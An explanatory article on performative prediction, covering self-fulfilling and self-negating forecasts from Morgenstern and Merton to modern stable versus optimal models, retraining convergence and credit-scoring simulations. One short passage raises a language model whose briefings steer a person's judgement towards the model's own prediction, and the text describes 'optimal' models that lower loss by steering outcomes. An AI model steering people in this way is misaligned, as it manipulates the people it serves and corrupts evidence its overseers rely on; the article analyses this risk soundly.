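# Performative prediction and self-fulfilling forecasts in machine learning

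## Predictions that change what they predict

A bank uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default (stop repaying). Suppose one applicant would have a 10% chance of default at the ordinary interest rate. The model estimates 20%, so the bank charges her a higher rate to cover the risk. Her monthly payments grow, and her chance of default rises to 20%. The prediction is now correct, although it would have been wrong at the ordinary rate. The bank has no record of how a loan at that rate would have gone, because it never made one to her.

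Researchers in machine learning call a prediction performative if making it changes the probability of the outcome it is about. A performative prediction is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome towards the prediction, as the bank's did, and self-negating if it moves the outcome away. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives an everyday example of each. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

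Both effects appear to the modeller as a change in the data, but data change for many other reasons. In a recession, more borrowers default, whatever their banks predicted about them. Engineers call this ordinary kind of change drift. To distinguish performative effects from drift, one must ask what would have happened to the same borrowers, in the same economy, under a different prediction. If a borrower's chance of default would have been the same, the prediction was not performative, however much defaults rose that year. The textbook formulation of machine learning cannot make this distinction, because it assumes that the model does not affect the process generating the data.

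### From Morgenstern to Simon

Long before machine learning, economists worried that predictions could change what they predict. In the 1920s, many of them hoped to use the new statistics to chart the course of the economy. Oskar Morgenstern argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting", 1928) that they could not, partly because an economy is too complex to show regular patterns. His other argument would hold even with perfect data. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", in the translation quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014).

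Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover. If Moriarty expects him to ride to Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station; if Moriarty expects him to get off early, Holmes should stay on. Any forecast of his move that Holmes knows about gives him a reason to make the other move. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse with more than two people, as in any real economy.

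His argument covers forecasts that defeat themselves. Twenty years later, the American sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and gave it the name still used today. He imagined a solvent bank in 1932 that is ruined when a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He observed that nothing like this happens in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Merton was most bothered that whoever spread the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error".

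Merton applied the self-fulfilling prophecy mainly to race. White trade unionists of the time justified excluding Black workers by calling them strikebreakers. Merton replied that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because men whom the unions kept out, and whom most employers would not otherwise hire, took the jobs that strikes left open. That some Black workers broke strikes is consistent with both explanations. So Merton looked at industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers, and reported that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared there. He gave no figures, and those industries may have differed in other ways, but this was the right kind of evidence to look for because it came from places where people had stopped acting on the prediction.

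Merton's definition is a little narrower than the one in use today because he required the belief to be false at the start. The modern term also covers cases like a bank charging more to someone who would probably have defaulted anyway, which can still raise her chance of default. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, lists other names for the idea, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and Donald MacKenzie's "Barnesian performativity".

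Two papers replied to Morgenstern in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with market prices, while a paper by Herbert Simon, who said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, dealt with election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster does not share, from public ones, which people hear and react to. They asked when a public prediction could still come true despite the reaction. They and Simon concluded that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance and publish a figure that will be correct once people have responded to it.

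### Why a correct public forecast can exist

After a forecaster publishes a prediction p, the outcome has probability g(p), where g is called the response function. The published prediction is correct when g(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of g.

A graph shows why a fixed point must exist if g is continuous, meaning its curve has no jumps. The horizontal axis is the prediction p, and the vertical axis is the resulting probability g(p), both running from 0 to 1. A prediction is correct where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because g(p) = p there. At p = 0 the curve cannot be below the diagonal, because no probability is less than 0. At p = 1 it cannot be above the diagonal, because no probability is more than 1. A continuous curve must therefore touch or cross the diagonal somewhere.

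If g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that g(p) − p equals 0 for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive, because it is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 work used Brouwer's fixed point theorem, the many-dimensional counterpart.

Suppose 52% of voters in an election would choose candidate A if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to back a winner, so each point above 50 in a published forecast adds 0.2 points to A's share. If a pollster publishes a forecast of p percent, A gets g(p) = 52 + 0.2(p − 50) percent. Publishing 52 gives A 52.4%, so a forecast that would have been correct if kept private becomes wrong once published. A published forecast is correct only if p = g(p). Solving p = 52 + 0.2(p − 50) gives 0.8p = 42, so p = 52.5.

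The 0.2 is invented. Real voters may rally to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that the literature disagrees about how strong each effect is. The existence argument holds for either effect. With an underdog effect of the same size, g(p) = 52 − 0.2(p − 50), and the correct figure is about 51.67.

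| Published figure for A | Result with a bandwagon effect | Result with an underdog effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52 | 52 |
| 51.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| 52 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| 52.5 | 52.5 | 51.5 |
| 60 | 54 | 50 |

Neither correct figure equals 52, which would have been the result without a poll. A pollster who publishes 52.5 in the bandwagon electorate correctly predicts the actual result, but that result is half a point above 52. The gap is harmless in this example, but if voters reacted more strongly to the poll, it could be large, and the published forecast would look just as accurate.

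The argument depends on continuity. Suppose voters care only about who is ahead. If the published figure for A is 50% or more, A's supporters relax and A gets 48%. If it is below 50%, they turn out in large numbers and A gets 52%. No published figure is correct, because the curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 50%. Morgenstern's example looks so hopeless because Holmes also switches outright from one station to the other. Small jumps make little difference. Real vote shares always move in steps because voters come in whole numbers, but if no step is bigger than 0.01 points, some published figure is correct to within 0.01 points.

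No theorem can settle whether people respond smoothly to a forecast. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, a philosophical reply to Simon, argues that his proof depends mainly on this sociological question. That seems right, but Simon was answering Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail. For that claim to be true, the graph of outcome against forecast would always have to jump over the line where the two are equal, so Simon needed only some cases where it did not.

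In practice, to publish 52.5 the pollster has to know the response function, including how far voters will believe the poll. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a correct public forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, however, showed how to learn valid forecasts from data without assuming continuity, by choosing among predictions at random.

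The theorem also doesn't guarantee that there is only one fixed point. In Merton's bank example, the chance of failure could stay near 2% while the published forecast is low, climb steeply as the forecast passes a middle value, and level off near 98%. This curve is continuous and crosses the diagonal three times, so a forecast of either almost certain survival or almost certain ruin would be correct if published. Palacio-Vera traces the difference to how people respond to what they expect others to do. Depositors in a bank run do what they expect others to do, and he finds that among such people a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was available, provided they believe it. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and the hard part in that case is working out the private forecast.

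### Loss and calibration

A loss measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known, with smaller numbers better. The most common loss for probabilities is squared loss, (y − p)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A predicted default probability of 20% has a loss of 0.04 if the borrower repays and 0.64 if she defaults.

If the true probability of default is q and the forecaster predicts p, the average squared loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is the forecaster's error, which is zero when p = q. The second part measures the uncertainty of the outcome, which is highest at 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. Someone forecasting a comet can't change q, so they can lower the loss only by bringing p closer to q. When the prediction is performative, q depends on the prediction through q = g(p), so the choice of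 p affects both parts. For the applicant at the start of this section, the bank's prediction of 20% was correct and had an average loss of 0.16. If the bank had predicted 10% and charged the ordinary rate, that prediction would also have been correct, but with an average loss of 0.09.

Calibration is a different test, and it needs many predictions. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p of them. If the bank assigns 20% to a thousand borrowers, about two hundred should default. This requirement is basic and fairly weak, since a bank can meet it by giving every borrower the overall default rate, without telling good risks from bad. Perdomo notes that the guarantee from 1954 was weaker still, because it ensured only that the average prediction matched the average outcome. If a bank predicts 0% for half its customers and 20% for the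 rest, and the true rates are the reverse, its average prediction and average default rate are both 10%, but its prediction is wrong for every customer. That hardly mattered to Simon, who had a single election result to forecast, but it matters a great deal for a model that issues a separate prediction for each person.

Calibration doesn't measure what caused the outcomes. Suppose the bank predicts a 20% chance of default for each of a thousand people and charges them a higher interest rate as a result. If each would have had a 10% chance of default at the ordinary rate, and the higher rate doubles that chance, then about two hundred of them default and the model is well calibrated on the bank's records.

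A language model can be in the bank's position when it predicts what someone would endorse after informed reflection and also writes the briefing they reflect on. Its choice of facts and emphasis may move the person's judgement towards the prediction, as the interest rate moved the borrower towards default. If the person ends up agreeing, their agreement alone doesn't show whether the model understood them well or its briefing persuaded them.

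## Choosing a standard: stable or optimal

Anyone who deploys a predictor that can change its own target should first write down what the predictions change. This applies to a bank's credit model and to a language model that briefs the people whose judgements it predicts. The bank, for example, has to say whether a high predicted risk affects only repayment, through the interest rate, or whether applicants also rearrange their finances to get a better score. It should also say how long each effect takes. Then it has to choose whether the model should be stable or optimal. Both standards are reasonable, but a model that meets one can fail the other.

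### The distribution map

The notation comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning. A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine what it predicts. Each data point Z combines a person's features X, such as her income and payment history, with an outcome Y, such as whether she repays. The distribution map D assigns to each model θ the data D(θ) that arise once that model is in use.

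The map is similar to the response function g(p), which applied to a single published forecast, but it applies to a model that gives each person her own prediction. It can describe changes in features as well as in outcomes.

In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention that sets the model to θ and leaves everything else alone. Data recorded while θ was in use can follow a different distribution. For instance, if the bank switches to a strict model whenever a recession begins, the data from that period also reflect the recession. The map also has a value for every model the bank has never tried, so the bank rarely knows much of it.

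### Two kinds of risk

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In words: put model θ to use, collect the data that result, and average the model's loss ℓ over them. The model appears twice in this recipe, once as the cause of the data and once as the thing under test. Perdomo and colleagues separate the two roles in what they call the decoupled performative risk:

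DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

In words: deploy θ, but use the resulting data to score θ′. (Some later papers, including Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the two models in the opposite order.)

A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no other model has lower loss on the data that θ_PS produces, so θ = θ_PS minimizes DPR(θ_PS, θ). A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk, so θ = θ_PO minimizes PR(θ). The test for stability compares all models on the same data, while the test for optimality evaluates each model on the data it would produce.

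### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The feature X is +1 or −1. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μ measures how much the feature affects the outcome directly, and ε measures how much the prediction affects it. For example, let Y = 1 mean that a borrower repays, let X be +1 for a clean payment record and −1 for a poor one, and set both μ and ε to 0.2.

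An analyst who ignores the feedback chooses θ = 0.2. The model then predicts that 70% of borrowers with clean records will repay, which would be right if nobody acted on predictions. But the favourable prediction helps them repay, and 74% do.

The stable model's prediction has to equal the resulting frequency. For clean records this means 0.5 + θ = 0.7 + 0.2θ, so θ = 0.25. The model predicts 75%, and 75% repay.

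The optimal model minimizes the average squared loss, which is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the prediction and q the true probability. For clean records, p − q is 0.8θ − 0.2 and q is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Poor records give the same loss by symmetry. The sum simplifies to PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| Model | Prediction for clean records | Share who repay | Squared error (p − q)² | Uncertainty q(1 − q) | Performative risk |
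|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.0016 | 0.1924 | 0.194 |
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though it predicts that 83.3% of borrowers will repay and only 76.7% do. The exaggeration adds 0.0044 to the squared error, but it also pushes repayment further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and lowers the loss by more than that amount. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944, which is higher than the stable model's. The optimal model achieves the lowest loss only because deploying it changes what borrowers do.

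This hurts borrowers with poor records. Their repayment rate would be 30% if the bank made no distinction between the two groups, but it is 25% under the stable model and 23.3% under the optimal model. The optimal model lowers the rate further because squared loss is smaller on average when outcomes are more certain, whether they are good or bad.

If the effect is self-negating, the optimal model's forecast is wrong in the opposite direction. With ε = −0.2, it predicts that 64.3% of borrowers with clean records will repay, and 67.1% do. Understating the difference between the groups keeps the outcomes from drifting back towards 50%.

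The tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives the example of a coin with μ = 0, whose feature is unrelated to the outcome until someone acts on it. The only stable model then predicts 50% for everybody, and it is correct. But if ε is between 0.5 and 1, this model has the highest performative risk. With ε = 0.75, for example, its loss is 0.25. A model with θ = 0.5 predicts that everyone with X = +1 will repay and nobody with X = −1 will. The shares who actually repay become 87.5% and 12.5%, and the loss falls to 0.125. If X recorded which side of the street a borrower lived on, this model would have halved the loss by causing borrowers on one side to repay more often than those on the other, as it predicted.

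### Which standard to require

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank collects data under its current model and fits the best model it can to those data. If the new model does no better on them, the current model is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces contain no evidence against it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that to certify a model as optimal, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would itself produce. Data from the current model do not in general contain that information.

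Refitting the model to the bank's records can even increase the loss. Suppose the bank happens to have deployed the optimal model, with θ = 0.333. Its records show that 76.7% of borrowers with clean records repay, so the model looks overconfident. The analysts refit it to θ = 0.267 and expect the loss to fall from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But borrowers respond to the new model once it is deployed, and the loss rises to 0.186.

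Stability seems the better requirement when people will read the model's output as a probability, since the optimal model may be systematically wrong about the outcomes it causes. But stability guarantees only the best of the available models, and if those are all too crude, the best one can still be wrong about many individuals. The stable model in the coin example is correct for both groups because θ is flexible enough to fit them.

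In Simon's election, the forecast determined a single result. A correct forecast therefore had zero loss, the lowest possible, so it was both stable and optimal. The two standards differ once some uncertainty remains that a model can reduce by changing the outcome.

Some deployers want to change outcomes. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, discuss school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. If the help works, the students graduate, and squared loss penalizes the predictions as wrong. A district that cares about graduation should include it in the loss, because the optimum for squared loss will steer students towards whichever outcome is easier to predict. One such loss is 1 − y, where y is 1 for a student who graduates and 0 for one who does not, so the loss depends only on the outcome.

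There may also be no stable model when people respond abruptly to predictions. For example, doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome sharply. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore uses a weaker standard, the stable mixture. The deployer picks a model at random from a fixed set each time, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have had lower average loss on the data pooled across these deployments. Such mixtures exist, at least to any desired accuracy, however abruptly people respond.

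Each forecast in a stable mixture may still be wrong. For example, suppose candidate A gets 48% of the vote if the published figure is 50% or more, and 52% if it is lower. A pollster who tosses a fair coin to choose between publishing 50% and 49.99% has an almost stable mixture, because A's result averages 50% and no fixed forecast would do noticeably better on those results. But whichever figure the pollster publishes will miss the result by about two points.

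### Changes in outcomes and changes in features

In the coin example, predictions change whether people repay but not their payment records. Kim and Perdomo call this outcome performativity. They write the probability of the outcome as p*(x, ŷ), a function of a person's features x and the prediction ŷ she receives. Outcome performativity simplifies the first step a great deal, because the deployer only needs to describe how each kind of person would respond to each possible prediction. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses the same definition and extends it to predictions by human experts.

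The simplification assumes that a person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about that person. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this assumption fails in a school with limited resources, where helping one student may leave less for another. It also fails for navigation, since a driver's travel time depends on where the service sends other drivers.

People may also change their features to get a better prediction. Researchers call the problem of learning under such behaviour strategic classification. In the standard model, a person with original features x₀ chooses the new features x that maximise

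u(x, θ) − c(x, x₀).

She weighs the benefit u of having features x under model θ against the cost c of changing her features from x₀ to x. This change does not affect her outcome Y.

Suppose 100 loan applicants have a savings account and 90% of them repay, while another 100 have none and 60% of them repay. The bank starts to favour applicants with accounts, and 50 people who lacked one open one. If opening an account doesn't change their ability to repay, the share of account holders who repay drops from 90% to 80%, although no one has become less likely to repay. If having an account helps people manage their money, and the 50 newcomers also repay at 90%, the share of account holders who repay stays at 90% and total repayments rise from 150 to 165.

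*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) calls the first response gaming and the second improvement. A deployer who treats every change as gaming will try to suppress some changes that would have helped everyone. The bank faces improvement if the feature causes repayment, and gaming if the feature is merely correlated with it. The standard model holds Y fixed, so it treats every response as gaming.

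If deployment changes only how many people have each set of features, and not how likely people with those features are to repay, the best prediction for each person stays the same and the model doesn't need to change. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows this for squared loss, provided that the model is flexible enough to fit every kind of person separately and that every kind still appears after deployment. Gaming does more damage because it changes how likely people with a savings account are to repay.

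### When effects accumulate

These definitions assume that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when the bank deploys it or which models it deployed before. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new credit model. Until applicants adapt, the data reflect earlier models as well as the current one.

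*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, d′ = Tr(d; θ), so the new data d′ depend on both the current model θ and the previous data d. In one of the paper's examples, the new data are a blend of the previous data and the full response to the current model.

In the coin example, the bank deploys the stable model, which predicts that 75% of people with clean records will repay, when 70% of them have been repaying. If half of the remaining adjustment happens each year, the repayment rate rises to 72.5% in the first year, 73.75% in the second and about 74.4% in the third. An auditor who checks after one year will find the forecast 2.5 points too high, and a bank that retrains on that year's data will discard a model whose forecast was becoming accurate.

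Brown and colleagues therefore define stability for a pair made up of a model and a data distribution. The pair is stable if keeping the model in place leaves the distribution unchanged and no other model has lower loss on that distribution. They judge optimality by long-run loss, which is a model's loss on the data that would eventually emerge if the deployer never changed the model. This measure leaves out losses along the way, which matter if the adjustment takes decades. It also requires the data to settle. If responses are too strong, redeploying the same model can make the population alternate between two states, and retraining can fail to converge where it would have converged without the memory.

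*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines stability without requiring the system to settle. It lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, as they might on a music platform that has shaped its listeners' tastes for years. A sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. This comparison still takes the listeners' history as given, so the platform cannot use it to learn what they would have liked under different recommendations.

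The assumption also fails when there is drift. Lee and Zrnic model each period's data as a mixture of one part that responds to the deployed model and another that changes for outside reasons, so the stable and optimal models both change over time. A credit model that was stable last year may no longer be stable in a recession, even if borrowers respond to its predictions exactly as before.

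## Retraining until the predictions settle

When a model's predictions stop matching the outcomes, organizations usually collect recent data and fit the model again. Perdomo and colleagues studied an idealized version of this practice, which they call repeated risk minimization. The bank deploys a model θₜ, waits for the data D(θₜ), and finds the model with the lowest loss on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θₜ) is the θ that minimizes DPR(θₜ, θ).

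The bank then deploys θₜ₊₁ and starts again. A model is stable if G returns it unchanged, so once the bank reaches a stable model, it has no further reason to retrain.

In the coin example, refitting turns θ into 0.2 + 0.2θ. A bank that starts by predicting 50% for everyone goes through these rounds:

| Model deployed | Prediction for clean records | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 70% |
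| θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| θ = 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| θ = 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |

Each prediction is the repayment rate from the round before. Each increase is a fifth of the previous one, so θ approaches the stable value of 0.25. If the effect were self-negating, with ε = −0.2, the predictions would be 0, 0.2, 0.16, 0.168 and so on, alternating below and above about 0.167 as they approach it.

### When retraining converges

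Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under three conditions, called sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity.

Sensitivity limits how much the data respond to the model. To measure the response, imagine two distributions as two piles of earth. The earth mover's distance W₁ is the least average distance that one has to move the earth to turn one pile into the other. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

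W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

In the coin example, raising θ by 0.1 makes 2% of borrowers with clean records repay instead of default, and 2% of those with poor records default instead of repay. The data move by 0.02, which is 0.2 times the change in θ, so ε in this example is also the sensitivity.

The slope of a loss is the rate at which it changes with the parameters. The loss is smooth, with constant β, if this slope changes by at most β per unit change in the model or in the data point. It is strongly convex, with constant γ, if it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. A bowl is strongly convex, but a tilted plane or a flat-bottomed valley is not. If the bottom is flat, a slight change in the data can move the lowest point a long way.

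Theorem 3.5 of the paper states that, under these conditions,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is less than 1, and retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, which matches the rate in the table. At that rate, three retrainings remove more than 99% of the distance to the stable model. With a factor of 0.9, removing that much takes 44 retrainings.

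The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, with their refitted versions, G(θ) and G(θ′).

1. G(θ) has the lowest loss on the data D(θ). Strong convexity makes this loss steeper the further one moves from its minimum, so at G(θ′) its slope is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
2. On the data D(θ′), the slope at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the minimum there. The slope on D(θ) must therefore come entirely from the difference between the two sets of data. Sensitivity limits that difference to ε‖θ − θ′‖, and smoothness limits its effect on the slope to β per unit. So the slope is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
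3. Together these give γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality.

(If the minimum is at the edge of the allowed range, the slope there may not be zero, but the inequality still holds.) The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem: a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together.

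### How retraining fails

Suppose a school tutors all its students if the predicted dropout rate is at least one half. With tutoring nobody drops out, and without it everybody does. If the school predicts 1, it provides tutoring and the rate is 0. It then retrains and predicts 0, so it cancels the tutoring and the rate is 1. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Their squared loss is 1 every year, the highest possible, while a constant prediction of one half would have a loss of 0.25. Because the dropout rate jumps when the prediction crosses one half, no finite ε satisfies the sensitivity condition. Perdomo and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that a stable model may not exist in such cases.

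They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing.

- **Without strong convexity.** Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range, on the opposite side of zero from the current model. Retraining ends up alternating between 1 and −1, however small ε is, unless it starts at the stable model, 0.
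- **Without smoothness.** With a loss that has a sharp kink, retraining can alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε), again for any positive ε.
- **With too much sensitivity.** For squared loss and the outcome y = 1 + εθ, refitting turns θ into 1 + εθ. If ε = 1, every retraining adds 1 and there is no stable model. If ε = 2, a model that starts at 0 goes to 1, 3, 7 and 15, although −1 is stable.

A deployer can check smoothness and strong convexity because they depend on the loss and class of models it chose. It can make a convex loss strongly convex by adding a penalty on large parameters (regularization). But sensitivity depends on other people's behaviour, so a bank can learn about it only by seeing how borrowers react to different models.

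### Smaller steps and limited data

Repeated gradient descent replaces each full refit with one small step. The bank can adjust θ in the direction that lowers the loss on current data, deploy the result, and repeat. With a step size of 0.25, the coin model goes through 0, 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196, approaching 0.25 more slowly than with full refits.

Even for very small steps, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee convergence for gradient descent only if ε was below γ/(β + γ), and they left open whether this stricter limit was necessary. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) that γ/β is the threshold for gradient descent too, given a suitable step size.

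The threshold is for the worst case, and beyond it small steps can still reach the stable model if the effect is self-negating. For example, if the outcome is 1 − 2θ, full refits give 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, overshooting further each time. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and settles at the stable value of 1/3. If the outcome is 1 + 2θ, small steps don't help because each one leads away from the stable model.

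So far the bank has known the whole distribution D(θ), but in practice it sees only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining on samples still gets close to the stable model with high probability if ε is below γ/(2β). However, the sample size they required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this requirement by analysing updates based on one data point at a time.

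Greedy deployment releases the updated model after every data point, while lazy deployment makes many updates on data from one deployed model before releasing the next. Both converge if ε is below γ/β. To reduce the average squared distance from the stable model to δ, greedy deployment needs a number of releases proportional to 1/δ. For lazy deployment, the number is proportional to 1/√δ if the number of updates between releases grows with the square of the round number. Ignoring constants, a target of 0.0001 takes 10,000 greedy releases or 100 lazy ones, although the lazy schedule uses more data in total.

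In their simulations, greedy deployment did better when predictions had weak effects, and lazy deployment did better near the threshold, where each greedy update barely moves the model towards stability. A bank would probably choose the lazy schedule anyway, since every release costs money and forces applicants to adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a deployer who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can run any number of rounds without deploying anything.

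### A credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulator built from a public credit dataset. They used data on 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features for each person. The simulated bank predicted default with logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, regularized to make the loss strongly convex.

Applicants can change how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. They want a low predicted risk, but changing a feature carries a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Their best response is to shift these features by −εθ, where a larger ε means a smaller penalty. These changes game the model without affecting whether applicants default.

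With small ε, retraining settled within a few rounds. With large ε, it failed to converge, and in a version with only two features the models oscillated. But the theorem's threshold, γ/β, was a poor predictor of where convergence would fail. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 was below it. Using the same simulator, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that retraining converged at ε = 100, roughly ten thousand times the threshold. The theorem has to hold for the worst-case response that its conditions allow, and the simulated applicants' responses were far from the worst case.

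Real applicants might respond differently. The researchers wrote the response rule and applied it to everyone, so the simulation tests the mathematics on realistic features but provides no evidence about how borrowers behave.

### Beyond the original conditions

The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gave the first convergence guarantees for such models by assuming that the data depend on a model's predictions, not its parameters. This is more realistic, since borrowers never see the parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. But the proof needs slightly stronger assumptions about the feedback. It also measures changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which compares how probable each data point is under the old and new distributions.

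*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proved that the known guarantees for retraining on the latest data alone are tight, and that methods that also use data from earlier rounds can do better. For example, if predicting θ makes the outcome 1 − θ, retraining on the latest data alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, while retraining on all the data so far gives 0, 1, 0.5 and then stays at 0.5.

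Above the threshold, a stable model may exist but be impractical to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is above 1. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any problem in this class. Stable mixtures avoid this difficulty. The paper shows that picking at random among all the models an ordinary learning algorithm produced gives such a mixture, if the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

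For squared loss, retraining on all past data is an algorithm of this kind. In the school example, its predictions are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. The loss falls to about 0.25, but every year either all the students drop out or none do.

Hardt considers models that influence the outcome more than anything else does. He assumes the average outcome is s + bf, where f is the prediction, b is the strength of the feedback, and s is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, s could be the watch time a video earns through its quality, and bf the extra time that prominent display adds. If s = 1 and b = 2, plain retraining from 0 gives predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15, which keep growing. Hardt adds a penalty of δf² to the squared loss, which changes the refitted prediction to (s + bf)/(1 + δ). Retraining then converges whenever |b| < 1 +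 δ. With δ = 3, the predictions from the same start are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and they settle at 0.5.

The settled predictions rank videos correctly by quality, since a video with s = 2 gets a prediction of 1. But the video with a prediction of 0.5 has a watch time of 2, four times the prediction. The penalty has made retraining converge to a model that is not stable for ordinary squared loss.

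Hardt also shows that two successive retrainings are enough to measure the feedback. In the coin example, θ rose first by 0.2 and then by 0.04. The ratio of these changes, 0.2, is ε. The bank could have used it to calculate the stable value, 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, without retraining again. This works if the response is linear and nothing else changes between the two retrainings. If a recession begins in that time, the ratio no longer measures the feedback alone.

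### From a pilot to the whole population

Organizations often test a model on a small group before releasing it to everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model will work for a population when both the test group and the population react to it. One of their examples is a navigation company that tries out a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area.

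In the worst case their assumptions allow, the test drivers fulfil the predictions while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. Retraining on the test drivers then creates what they call an empirical echo chamber, in which the model fits behaviour that the rest of the population will not share and its measured error looks reassuringly low.

Rodemann and colleagues' upper bounds on the model's extra error increase with the share of the test group whose data change in response to predictions. The bounds can also increase with each retraining, exponentially if the responses are strong enough. The initial model, fitted before anyone reacted, therefore has the best guarantee. They advise releasing that model and using all the later rounds to estimate how many people will react and how the population will shift.

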